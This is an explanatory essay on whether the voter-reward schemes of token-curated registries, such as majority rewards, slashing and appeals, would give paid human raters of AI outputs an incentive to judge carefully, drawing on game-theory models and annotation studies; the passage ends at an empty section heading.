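# Whether voter rewards from token-curated registries work for paid human raters of AI outputs

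## How a registry pays its voters and what AI raters are paid to do

A token-curated registry is a list on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). People who hold the list's own digital token, rather than an editor, vote on its entries. Holders earn tokens when they vote with the winning side, and in some versions they lose tokens when they vote with the losing side. *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting* (Crites, Maller and colleagues, 2020) describes registries as a way for users to curate a list about the real world together, with uses ranging from simple joint lists to slowing the spread of misinformation online. The earliest working example, adChain, lists the domains of web publishers with real human audiences so that advertisers can avoid paying for fake audiences.

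Companies that train AI have a similar problem. They pay people, known as raters or annotators, to judge what AI models write. A rater can guess, copy or follow the crowd instead of reading carefully, and often nobody can say what the right answer was. The registries' payment rule looks attractive here because it compares voters only with one another, so it needs no answer key. Whether it would make raters judge carefully and report honestly depends on exactly what the rule pays for and how closely a rater's position resembles a token holder's.

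### Goldin's design

Mike Goldin set out the standard version of the token-curated registry in *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* in 2017. His running example is a list of colleges whose graduates, on average, pay off their debts within ten years. Students want the list to be accurate, and colleges want to be on it because students read it. Token holders may not care about colleges or students, but they want the price of their tokens to rise.

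1. A college applies by locking up a deposit in the registry's token. If nobody objects within a set period, the college joins the list without any vote, and it gets its deposit back whenever it chooses to leave.
2. Anyone who puts down a matching deposit can challenge the college, either during that period or at any time after it has joined. Only one challenge can run against an entry at a time.
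3. A challenge triggers a vote among token holders, in which each token counts as one vote. Voters first submit sealed ballots, in practice a scrambled code that they compute from their vote, and open them only after the first stage has closed. This is commit-reveal voting.
4. The loser of the vote, college or challenger, forfeits its deposit. A fixed percentage goes to the winner of the dispute as compensation for the risk it took. Voters on the majority side share the rest in proportion to the tokens they voted with.

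Suppose the deposit is 100 tokens, the challenger wins, and the registry gives half of a forfeited deposit to the winning party. The challenger gets back its own 100 tokens and receives 50 of the college's. The other 50 go to the majority voters in proportion to the tokens they hold, regardless of effort. If the voters who chose to reject the college held 1,000 tokens in total, one who held 200 receives 10 tokens, while one who held 20 and spent just as long reading the college's accounts receives one.

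In the same example, a challenger would gain 50 tokens or lose 100, so it needs a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. Goldin treats the winner's percentage as the way to set this threshold. He also insists that the two deposits be equal, since voters would otherwise have a financial reason to vote against whichever party deposited more. If a listed college's deposit has fallen below the current minimum, a challenge simply removes the college, and both sides get their deposits back.

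Each registry sets its own deposit size, lengths for the application period and the two voting stages, winner's percentage, and share of votes a college needs. Goldin somewhat misleadingly calls the last setting a "vote quorum". It is a threshold among the tokens that voted, so 50 means a simple majority, and it sets no minimum turnout. The security firm ConsenSys Diligence noted in its *TCR Audit Report* that a challenge succeeds if nobody votes on it, which the auditors found surprising but probably right.

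Token holders can also vote to change the registry's settings. For example, if the token's price fell so far that cheap applications arrived faster than anyone could check them, holders could raise the deposit. Goldin considered the best way to do this an open question.

Goldin regards sealed ballots and token weighting as the two essential features of the vote. Sealing the ballots keeps the running count from influencing people who have not voted yet. Weighting votes by tokens gives the most say to those with the most to lose, on the theory that they will take the most care. Neither feature makes voters look at the evidence. In version 1.0, voters on the losing side forfeit nothing, and Goldin warned that some might vote by coin flip.

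Version 1.1 added slashing, which takes a fraction of the losing voters' tokens and gives it to the winning voters. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Token Curated Registries*, wrote this version down as a mathematical model. The pot for majority voters there is

D(1 − d) + s × (tokens on the losing side),

where D is the forfeited deposit, d the fraction that goes to the winning party, and s the fraction slashed. (When the challenger loses, the model leaves the challenger's own tokens out of the slashing, because it has already lost its deposit.) Take the earlier case and add 600 tokens on the losing side and a slash of 10 percent. The losing voters give up 60 tokens, the pot grows from 50 to 110, and the voter with 200 tokens now receives 22. Had that voter been on the losing side, the vote would have cost 20 tokens. The difference between landing on the right and the wrong side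 of the majority has gone from 10 tokens to about 40.

Sources differ on whether adChain slashed the stakes of losing voters. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?*, an economic analysis of the design, cites adChain as a registry where the minority loses its stake. According to the documentation for adChain's code, losing voters receive no reward, but no tokens are ever lost. The two sources may describe different releases.

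### Reward now, price later

A token holder who votes can profit in two ways, which may favor opposite votes. The majority reward arrives as soon as the vote closes and depends on which side the voter took. The voter's tokens may also rise in price later, if the list is good enough for students to consult it and for colleges to want a place.

Goldin calls the first kind of motive tactical and the second strategic. Tactically, holders should challenge and reject every applicant, because each rejection brings in a deposit. But nobody would read an empty list or pay to join it, so the token would lose its value. This is why he thinks a registry needs its own token. If the deposits were in Bitcoin, holders could take applicants' money without affecting Bitcoin's price.

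A voter with 200 tokens who wins 10 more has increased the holding by 5 percent, so a price drop of slightly less than 5 percent wipes out the gain. But the 10 tokens depend on how this voter votes, while the price depends on how everybody votes. If the other 800 majority tokens would have carried the vote anyway, the price drops by the same amount whichever way this voter goes. The price drop then gives the voter no reason to protect the list, and voting with the majority still earns the 10 tokens.

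Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari multiply the two rewards in their model, so a voter's payoff is the number of tokens held after the vote times the price of a token after the vote. They assume that the price rises with the quality of the list, and that everyone knows exactly how good each candidate is and how admitting it would affect the price. Both assumptions are optimistic, and the second removes the problem that a company hiring raters is trying to solve, which is that judging quality takes work.

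### The rater's job

Most rating of AI outputs is some form of comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants read a user's query with two answers side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers started with 972 judgments and threw out 151 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, while picking sides at random would give about 50 percent. Ten people is a small sample, but the result suggests a problem for any scheme that pays raters for agreeing with each other, because these raters often disagreed with their own earlier choices.

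Other projects don't let raters choose a middle option. The 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to choose the better of two long research reports, with no ties allowed, and write one to three sentences on the main reason. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Majority votes are therefore already normal in this work, where they settle which label goes into the data. The registries went further and paid each voter according to whether they voted with the majority.

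Scoring is the second common task. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), people hired through Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, scored the overall quality of answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 5, in sessions of 15 examples. Separate sessions had 20 comparisons each. Some jobs combine scoring and comparison. Raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each answer on points such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side.

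A rater may also have to find errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model, using online research. Raters could label a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", or say that they could not confidently assess it. In the first round, 475 people each checked about 25 sentences an hour. Skipping the research saves the most time in this kind of rating.

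Ratings feed into training through a reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the usual data as a prompt, two answers, and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if the second. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of these records until it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. They then train the main AI model to write answers that score well, so a careless label harms the main model indirectly, through the reward model. An attentive rater comparing a stronger model with a weaker one will tend to favour the stronger, while a casual rater may pick each about half the time, but nothing in a single record shows which kind of rater labelled it.

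Developers also use ratings to check whether training worked. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared answers from the same model before and after training, in random order and without knowing which was which. Four AI models judged the same pairs, and the researchers reported each group's majority verdict separately. Human raters increasingly work alongside AI judges.

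Some of this work may have no right answer. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) team repeatedly found pairs of answers so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators could not confidently say which was better. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the researchers wanted disagreement. They hired 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling platform and told them to go by their own opinion instead of an external rubric. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would have undercut that instruction, because a rater with an unusual opinion would have earned more by hiding it.

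### What scalable oversight adds

Rating gets harder as AI models take on work that people cannot easily check. Scalable oversight, which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues prefer to call "amplified oversight", is the search for ways to supervise AI on such work, usually by having other AI systems help the human supervisor. Their post about their research at Google DeepMind describes two approaches. One gives the rater an AI assistant that points out flaws or does part of the checking. The other assigns each item to a human or an AI, depending on which is more likely to be right.

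Jain and colleagues tried both on the 1,918 Gemini sentences. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual human raters and 80.6 percent for the raters' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

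The easy items go to the AI, so the company is now paying human raters to judge the doubtful ones, which take the most effort to check and where a lazy answer is hardest to spot. Raters with an AI assistant can also avoid the work in a new way, by copying its suggestions. Raters did rely too heavily on the AI when it displayed its explanation, confidence and label.

### Terms from economics and game theory

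Arguments about paying voters and raters keep returning to a handful of ideas.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the paid votes or ratings. Fact-checking a sentence is like guessing the weight of a cake, which a kitchen scale can settle, whereas choosing the nicer of two poems is like picking the tastiest cake and has no ground truth. Even for facts, the ground truth can come from people. Jain and colleagues marked their raters against "golden" labels from other, high-quality human raters.

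A payment rule is *incentive-compatible* if careful, honest work is each person's best choice, at least when everyone else is also working honestly. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion in 1972, and the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) illustrates it with a rule for selling a piano that is not incentive-compatible. Erika owns the piano, which is worth 400 to her and 600 to Peter. They name prices at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both are honest, they trade at 500. But if Erika names 500, the price rises to 550, so she gains by exaggerating. Peter has the same reason to name a low price. If he names 480 when she names 500, there is no sale, even though the piano is worth more to him than to her.

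An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because when everyone else does it, a driver who switches to the left only endangers himself. Driving on the left is another that works equally well. The same rule can have several equilibria, some much better than others, so showing that honest work is an equilibrium does not show that people will work honestly.

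Which one they end up in may depend on a *focal point*, the answer people expect others to give when they cannot confer. In the classic example, two strangers must meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place, and surprisingly many people choose noon at Grand Central Station. In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin proposed that Ethereum, the blockchain he helped found, use focal points to pay people for information. Participants submit a sealed answer, such as the dollar price of a currency, and then reveal it. The system sorts the answers and pays everyone whose answer falls in the middle half. Buterin expected people to report the real price because "the truth is arguably the most powerful Schelling point" (another name for a focal point).

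A registry's majority reward applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question. Buterin's own illustration shows the idea's weakness. Two prisoners go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight, and most people pick 100000 because it stands out, though it is no truer than the other seven. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* argues more generally that truth is seldom the only focal point, and that the others are a greater threat when the truth takes a lot of work to discover. Looking up a currency's price takes seconds, while checking a long research report may take an afternoon.

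*Free-riding* means sharing in a benefit while leaving the work to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume on draining a meadow. Two neighbours who own it together can agree to drain it, since each knows the project will fail if he shirks. A thousand owners cannot, because each will look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Token holders are like the thousand owners, as one holder's careful vote raises the token's price for all of them.

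Raters can free-ride in much smaller groups. Suppose three people judge each item, the majority decides, and a careful rater is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Three careful raters produce the right label about 97 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to 90 percent if one of them flips a coin instead, 70 percent if two do, and 50 percent if all three do. The first rater to stop working does the least harm and is the least likely to be caught, since a busy project manager might never notice a drop from 97 to 90 percent.

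### How the two jobs differ

Token holders who help ruin a registry lose some money when the token's price falls, even if the loss is small compared with the reward for voting with the majority. Paid raters face no comparable loss for helping to spoil a reward model, unless the company notices and stops offering them work.

| | Registry voter | AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the items? | Applicants and challengers. Holders then choose which votes to join. | The company or researchers, who usually assign them in batches. |
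| Who sets the pay? | Token holders, by voting on the deposit and its division. | The company or researchers buying the ratings. |
| Who owns a stake? | Every voter, through tokens whose price may follow the list's quality. | The company. The rater normally owns no share in the model. |
| Who can check the answer? | Often anyone willing to do the research, though only a new challenge can reverse a vote. | The buyer, where a trusted label exists. For matters of taste or very difficult work, perhaps nobody. |

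## Models of paying voters to agree with the majority

A voter who loses nothing by being wrong can earn the majority reward without looking at the evidence. Goldin pointed out that voters may flip coins, or may fall into always voting the same way to be on the winning side, which he called "vote memeing". He thought vote memeing did more harm. Coin-flippers' votes roughly cancel out, leaving the decision to the few who checked the evidence, whereas a large bloc that always votes one way outvotes those few every time.

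Suppose 100 people with one token each vote on a college that doesn't deserve its place, and 20 of them have read its accounts and vote to reject it. The college keeps its place about one time in a hundred if the other 80 flip coins, and every time if they always vote to accept.

The same thing happens in the earlier panel of three raters, each right 90 percent of the time when careful. If two of them flip coins, the panel's accuracy falls to 70 percent. If those two always choose the left-hand answer instead, and the company has shuffled the answers, the label is right only half the time. Yet always choosing left pays best if each rater gets a bonus for voting with the majority of the three. Three careful raters each collect the bonus 91 percent of the time and three coin-flippers 75 percent of the time, while three raters who always choose left collect it every time without doing any work.

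Goldin's only safeguard was the voters' interest in the token's price, and he admitted that nobody knew how strongly it would influence them. Raters own no tokens, so the reward alone would have to make checking worthwhile for them.

### What a careful vote costs

In *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, an article for the research arm of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, the academics Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall calculate how large the reward has to be. In their model, people vote for A or B, and everyone initially believes that A is right with probability q, which is more than one half. Voting costs c. Looking into the question costs a further k and reveals the right answer for certain. Voters care only about money, and those who side with the majority of the people hired to check receive a reward p.

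If all the others check, then

- a voter who also checks earns p − c − k;
- a voter who simply votes A earns qp − c on average.

Checking is worthwhile only if p − k is at least qp, which means

p ≥ k / (1 − q).

Checking raises a voter's chance of being paid from q to 1, for an expected gain of (1 − q)p, where p is the payment. Checking is worthwhile only if this gain covers its cost.

In their example, an organisation wants three of five token holders to vote and two of those three to check first, with q = 0.6. It doesn't know anyone's costs, so it has to ask. So that nobody gains by exaggerating, it bases each person's pay on the costs of others who are more expensive. The third-cheapest checker would spend $11, so each of the two checkers gets 11/0.4 = $27.50. The third voter only votes, but must get 0.6 × 27.50 = $16.50, because with less this voter would do better to pose as a checker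 and guess. The organisation pays $71.50 in total for work that costs the three voters $23.

Not all of that excess comes from the majority reward. If the organisation could see who had checked, the same method would pay the checkers $23 each and the third voter $12, or $58 in total. Most of the excess is therefore the price of not knowing people's costs, which matters less to a company that can look up the going rate for an hour of rating. Invisible effort adds only $13.50 here, but that part grows quickly as the answer becomes easier to guess:

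| Chance that the likelier answer is right (q) | Reward for each checker | Pay for the voter who doesn't check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $27.50 | $16.50 | $71.50 |
| 0.8 | $55 | $44 | $154 |
| 0.9 | $110 | $99 | $319 |
| 0.95 | $220 | $209 | $649 |

Bueno de Mesquita and Hall conclude that buying informed votes this way is probably feasible only when q is close to one half. They add that this is also when informed votes are most useful, which may be true of an organisation choosing between two policies but is less true of AI ratings. If a model gets 95 percent of its sentences right, the company wants human raters for the other 5 percent. But a rater who marks every sentence "Accurate" will be right 95 percent of the time, so the bonus has to be 20 times the cost of checking.

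For raters, q is the accuracy of the best guess they can make without effort. If a company shuffles the two answers in a comparison, raters can't use position as a clue, but they can still go by length or formatting, or paste the task into a chatbot.

Some of the model's assumptions fit paid raters, who mostly don't care which answer wins and usually don't see one another's votes. The assumption that checking always reveals the right answer doesn't fit them, and dropping it raises the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile. Suppose three raters are each right 90 percent of the time after checking and 60 percent of the time when guessing (q = 0.6). If the other two check, a rater who also checks lands in the majority 91 percent of the time, and one who guesses does so 67 percent of the time. The bonus then has to be about 4.2 times the cost of checking, compared with 2.5 times under the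 simple formula. If guesses are also right 90 percent of the time, checking doesn't improve a rater's chance of landing in the majority, so no bonus is large enough.

Raters paid to agree with the majority could easily end up copying an AI's verdicts, and the company would then be paying human wages for the AI's labels. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI system was right more often than individual raters. As long as its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, a rater who could see its verdict would have matched careful colleagues more often by copying it than by doing the research.

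Slashing can reduce the fee needed, because the condition depends on the gap between what a voter gets for winning and for losing. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, calculate this for a blockchain court that draws jurors at random, pays those who agree with the outcome and takes deposits from those who don't. With three jurors who are each right 90 percent of the time after studying a case, their formula implies that a fee slightly above the cost of the work is enough to make studying worthwhile, provided the deposit is large enough. It must be about twice the fee if a lazy juror can guess right 60 percent of the time, and about eight times the fee if the guess is right 80 percent of the time. They also want all the cases in one court to need similar effort, since jurors might otherwise work on the easy ones and guess on the hard ones. By contrast, a company that gives its easy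 items to an AI leaves its raters with mostly hard ones.

### When voters choose how hard to work

A rater can check an output carefully or just skim it. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) let each juror choose an amount of effort λ, measured in money. The juror's impression of the case is right with probability f(λ), which is one half at zero effort and rises with more effort, but by less each time. The juror then votes with or against this impression, and pay depends only on what share of the jury voted the same way.

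Let Q be the pay gap, meaning how much more a juror expects to earn by voting for the right answer than for the wrong one, given how the others vote. A little more effort raises the chance of being right at the rate f′(λ), and being right is worth Q. The juror therefore works up to the point where

f′(λ) × Q = 1,

and doesn't work at all if f′(0) × Q is 1 or less.

Their example function is f(λ) = 1 − e^(−λ)/2. Its slope is e^(−λ)/2, so the juror stops where e^(−λ) = 2/Q, which gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/Q. A pay gap of 2 or less produces no effort. A gap of 5 gives 80 percent accuracy, 10 gives 90 percent and 20 gives 95 percent, so halving the error rate always requires doubling the gap.

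The catch is that the gap depends on the other jurors. Suppose three raters each get a bonus b for being in the majority, and each of the other two is right with probability a. If those two disagree, the third rater wins either way. The pay gap is therefore b × (a² − (1 − a)²), which simplifies to b × (2a − 1). With a bonus of 12.5, there are three possibilities:

- If the others are right 90 percent of the time, the gap is 10, and the third rater also works up to 90 percent.
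- If they are right 60 percent of the time, the gap is 2.5, and the third rater stops at 60 percent.
- If they flip coins, the gap is zero, and so is the third rater's effort.

All three are equilibria under the same bonus. The middle one is a tipping point. If raters expect slightly less than 60 percent from their colleagues, they will do less themselves, which lowers the gap again, until nobody is working. With a bonus below 8, coin-flipping is the only equilibrium.

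Caragiannis and Schwartzbach give a short proof that no payment schedule can eliminate the coin-flipping equilibrium. If nobody makes any effort, each vote is equally likely to be right or wrong. For any one juror, the others are then as likely to cast, say, seven right votes and three wrong ones as three right and seven wrong. Voting for the right answer therefore has the same expected pay as voting for the wrong one, whatever the payment schedule, so no juror has a reason to work out which is right. The proof covers slashing as well as rewards, and it also applies to raters as long as their pay depends only on how many others agreed with them.

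Every good equilibrium also has a mirror image, in which all jurors do the same work but vote against what they find. They agree with one another exactly as often and earn exactly as much, but a jury that was right 90 percent of the time is now wrong 90 percent of the time. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) contains a more general version. People can always agree to swap the labels, and a payment rule designed without knowing their prior beliefs cannot detect the swap, so no such rule can guarantee that honesty pays better than every other equilibrium. I find it hard to see how raters who never talk to one another would all come to vote backwards, and I wouldn't count this among the practical dangers.

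An honestly mistaken majority is much easier to imagine. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach call a juror "misinformed" if more effort makes the juror's impression less accurate. A rater who knows little mathematics might be misinformed about a fluent but faulty proof, finding it more convincing the longer they study it. In their model, jurors also see the outcomes of earlier cases, and a juror whose opinion usually loses learns to vote the opposite way. This helps if most jurors are well informed, because the misinformed ones then correct for their bad judgment. If most are misinformed, the well-informed jurors learn to vote against what they know.

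Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated this with 100 jurors over 50 rounds. When the reward for being in the majority was 2.5 or less, the verdicts were mostly random. Above that level, they quickly became nearly always right if enough jurors were well informed, and nearly always wrong otherwise. A larger reward made jurors work harder but didn't correct their misinformation. Jurors who began with very little effort never increased it, which fits the tipping point above. One pay schedule, which the researchers had computed as the cheapest way to get 75 percent of votes right, gave good verdicts at first and worse ones in later rounds.

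How far these results apply to paid raters depends on how much the raters learn about each other's votes. If a company shows the bonus for each item, its experts can tell how the others voted and learn when to withhold their own judgment. They learn much less if the company pays one sum for a batch of 50 items.

### How honest voters drift towards one answer

In Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model, jurors can vote with or against their impression, but they cannot choose to vote "yes" regardless of it. Real raters can, and they can come to do so without meaning to cheat. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this can happen when people have finer impressions than the form lets them express.

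Suppose a company has raters mark answers "high" or "low" and pays them if they match one other rater. Each rater's impression of quality falls on a continuous scale where the average is 0, and combines something all raters pick up with personal noise of the same size. The company asks raters to mark "high" anything above 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but the other rater's impression is probably somewhat closer to average. It has only about a 48 percent chance of being above 0.1, so "low" pays slightly better.

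Raters with impressions just above the line therefore switch to "low", which moves the effective line up to, say, 0.13. Raters just above 0.13 then switch for the same reason, and the line keeps moving up until everyone says "low" about everything. If the company had set the line below average, it would have moved down until everyone said "high". The line stays put only if it is at exactly 0, and even then any small disturbance sets it moving. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that always giving one answer is an equilibrium under this payment rule however the impressions are distributed.

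Both main assumptions are realistic for raters. A rater's impression of a research report has more detail than a vote of "A" or "B" can express, and companies often want raters to draw the line far from the average answer, for instance when they should flag only seriously harmful answers. The drift depends on raters noticing which way their colleagues lean, so it would probably be slow where they get little feedback. Later research on scoring raters against each other includes rules under which raters gain nothing by always giving the same answer.

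Paying for agreement also discourages people from using specialist knowledge. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of a game that pays two players for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other will, does better to write "lynx". The review argues that such games pay people to guess the majority opinion and can elicit common knowledge at best. If a company hires a doctor and two laypeople to rate medical answers, and pays all three for agreeing, it gives the doctor an incentive to answer as a layperson would.

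### The best case for paying only the winners

The newest model is more favorable to the majority reward. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study representatives who vote on proposals for the Cardano blockchain and share a fixed budget. They compare paying representatives in proportion to their effort, however they vote, with paying only those on the winning side, and only if that side includes most of the representatives. The first rule gives representatives no reason to vote either for or against their honest opinion. Under the second, if all of them have worked equally hard and the others vote honestly, each one does strictly better by voting honestly too.

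Paying only the winners can also get representatives to work harder for the same average pay. In an example with three representatives, this rule supports an equilibrium in which the group decides correctly 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent under the first rule. Each representative receives 0.4 on average in both cases, but after subtracting the cost of effort, each keeps 0.083 in the more accurate equilibrium and 0.133 in the other. The winners-only rule also supports an equilibrium with the lower effort, which all three would prefer to the more accurate one. Equilibria in which everybody accepts or everybody rejects also remain.

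The model may not apply directly to raters. In it, people who delegate their votes notice which representatives work hard and give them more voting weight, so the payment rule can reward effort through that weight. A company has no such signal of how carefully a rater read an answer.

One of Beccuti and Schneider's negative results applies directly to rating AI answers. Suppose that most answers are fine, and that two raters skim so lightly that they always vote "fine". A third rater checks properly and finds an error. Because the other two votes are fixed and pay can't depend on whether the answer is actually wrong, the third rater's expected pay for each vote is the same whether or not there is an error. A rule that paid more for voting "error" when the rater found one would also pay more for it when the rater found nothing, so the company can at best make the two votes pay the same. Whenever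 one answer is more likely from the start, no payment rule in the model rewards honest voting at every combination of effort levels, although a rule may still do so when everyone works equally hard.

They also show that a fixed budget can't support a large careful committee. The members' total effort can't cost more than the budget, so if all do equal work, each does less as the group grows, and the group's advantage over picking the likelier answer shrinks towards nothing. Registries have this problem because the voters share one forfeited deposit. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* gives a formula for how many careful voters the deposit can support if half of it goes to the voters and those who don't check vote at random. When checking gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, the number is a fifth of the deposit divided by the cost of checking, so a deposit of 100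 tokens and a cost of 4 tokens would support five voters. Companies that pay each rater separately can avoid this limit, but only by spending more on every item.

### Is the truth the obvious answer?

Defenders of these systems know that bad equilibria exist, but they argue that voters will settle on the good one because the truth is the focal point. Lesaege and colleagues accept that a subjective dispute may have no obvious answer for everyone to pick. They argue that some verdicts still seem more likely to win than others, and that a juror only needs to earn more than they lose over many cases.

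Schuh (2026) spells out the argument in *Accord*, a design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain. A juror's expected pay from voting for an option rises with the probability that this option becomes the final ruling, so the juror should vote for the expected winner. If jurors believe that the others are better than chance at recognising the right answer, the right answer is the most likely winner. Each step is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on that belief. Jurors are better than chance only if they look at the evidence, which the payment was supposed to make them do.

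Alex Tabarrok's *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* replies that voters can also coordinate on something other than the truth, which is sometimes easier to find. They can coordinate on a shared prejudice. Tabarrok reports that adChain's voters rejected Facebook and the New York Times as real publishers because they correctly guessed that most voters disliked those companies. Voters can also coordinate around someone who loudly announces a plan to vote "reject" with 1,000 tokens, or around an arbitrary pattern, such as accepting on even dates and rejecting on odd ones, once it has worked a few times.

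In *Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?*, his summary on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok concludes that registries are likely to work when good information is available at low cost, as in Buterin's original examples. He thinks making information cheaper will often be more useful than adjusting the voting rules, because perhaps no rules will work without "high-quality, low-cost information."

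I think this is the most useful advice in the debate for a company that pays raters, and the k/(1 − q) formula shows how to follow it. Halving the effort of checking halves the necessary bonus. An AI assistant can reduce that effort by finding the relevant sources, but if it also displays its verdict, raters can guess the majority answer more accurately without checking, and the necessary bonus rises again. Showing the sources without the verdict, which worked best in Jain and colleagues' study, would therefore suit a majority reward too.

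### Paying by the final ruling

Kleros and Accord use appeals as well as focal points. In both courts, anyone who thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal by paying for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of 3 is followed by panels of 7, then 15, then 31. Both courts pay the jurors of every round according to whether they voted for the final ruling, even if the majority of their own panel voted differently.

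The possibility of a reversal on appeal gives a Kleros juror a reason to vote against the other jurors. Suppose three jurors each stand to earn a fee f and have a deposit D at risk, and one of them is sure that the other two are about to make the same mistake. Let r be the chance that someone appeals and a later panel reverses the ruling.

- If the juror holds out and the ruling is reversed, the juror takes the whole round's fees and both of the others' deposits, 3f + 2D. If it stands, the juror loses D.
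- If the juror goes along and the ruling stands, the juror earns f. If it is reversed, the juror loses D.

Holding out pays better whenever r is above 1/4, whatever the fee or deposit. Under an ordinary majority reward, it would never pay. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

Larger panels should also be more accurate if jurors' mistakes are independent and each juror is right more than half the time. By Schuh's figures, if each juror is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right 57 percent of the time in a panel of 3 and 71 percent in a panel of 31. If each is right 90 percent of the time, three jurors already reach 97 percent and appeals add little. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 43 percent with 3 jurors to 29 percent with 31. Jurors who share the same misleading sources provide fewer independent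 opinions than their number suggests. If raters share a blind spot about AI outputs, each appeal to a larger panel would make a bad label harder to overturn.

The larger difficulty for AI rating is that somebody has to appeal. Schuh notes that nothing forces the losing side of a dispute to do so, but in a court case that side at least has money at stake. When raters prefer the wrong one of two chatbot answers, nobody knows they have lost anything, so the company would have to order the reviews itself. If it picked a tenth of all items at random, r could be at most 0.1, well short of one in four.

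It could instead send every split vote to a larger panel, so that any dissent would trigger a review. Under the same fees and deposits, dissent would pay if the larger panel had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. But the larger panel would never review unanimous mistakes, including those made when every rater always chooses the left-hand answer.

No panel reviews the last panel, so its members are again paid for agreeing with one another. The company could replace them with experts it trusts and pay those experts a flat fee. It would then have ground truth for the items the experts review and could pay the other raters for being right about those items instead of for agreeing.

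## Models of token ownership, deposits and challenges

In addition to rewarding votes that match the majority, token-curated registries use token ownership, deposits and challenges, which paid rating work normally lacks. If a registry's accuracy comes from these features, a company that copies only the majority reward won't get the same accuracy.

### What a small owner gains from checking

Suppose a holder owns 0.1 percent of a registry's tokens and would have to spend $5 worth of time reading a college's accounts to vote carefully. A careful vote would add $1,000 to the registry's total value, leaving the holders as a group $995 better off. But this holder's own tokens would gain only $1, for a net loss of $4. A holder would need at least 0.5 percent of the tokens to recover the $5, even if their vote were certain to decide the result. If it had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, they would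 need 5 percent.

Tsoukalas and Falk (2019) present a general model of this problem in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*. Holders score an item of unknown quality, and the registry averages their scores, giving more weight to those with more tokens. The closer the average is to the item's true quality, the more the tokens are worth. Before voting, holders can work to judge the item more precisely. Each holder does all of their own work but receives only a share of the gain, so unless one person owns all the tokens, holders do less work than a manager acting for all of them would want.

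The shortfall grows with the number of owners. For equal holders who start out knowing nothing about the item, the model's formulas imply that with 16 holders the average squared error is twice what the manager would choose, and with 256 it is four times what the manager would choose.

Beccuti and Schneider contrast such owners with the paid representatives in their model, who don't care about the outcome and need compensation to make any effort. Most raters are in the representatives' position.

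### Do token-weighted votes help?

Goldin argued that votes should be weighted by tokens because people with more to lose take more care. Tsoukalas and Falk agree that larger holders work harder, but attribute this to ownership alone. Larger holders gain more when the list improves, and would work just as hard if every holder's vote counted equally.

Whether token weights improve accuracy depends on who holds the tokens. If everyone reports an honest estimate and is equally well informed, equal weights do better, and their advantage grows as the tokens become more concentrated. In a yes-or-no vote, the earlier panel of three careful raters is right 97 percent of the time with equal votes. If one rater controls more than half the votes, the panel's accuracy falls to 90 percent, because that rater alone decides the result.

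Token weighting can help when the best-informed people also hold the most tokens, but not when their share is too large. In an example with two holders, one has a typical error of 1 and the other has a typical error of 1.5. Weighting by tokens beats equal weights only while the better-informed holder owns between 50 and about 88 percent of the tokens. Above that, the other holder's opinion gets too little weight, even though it is still useful.

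Voters can get around the weights by exaggerating their scores. For example, a holder with few tokens who thinks an item is better than expected can score it even higher to make up for their small weight. If everybody does this correctly, the exaggerations cancel out the weights and the average is as accurate as the holders' information allows. But each voter needs to know how well informed all the others are, and a single voter who reports an honest estimate is enough to spoil the result. Exaggerated scores would also cause problems for a company that wants to read individual ratings as well as averages.

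A company doesn't need token ownership, deposits or challenges. It can give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past, if it can find out which raters those are.

### Ownership and the majority reward together

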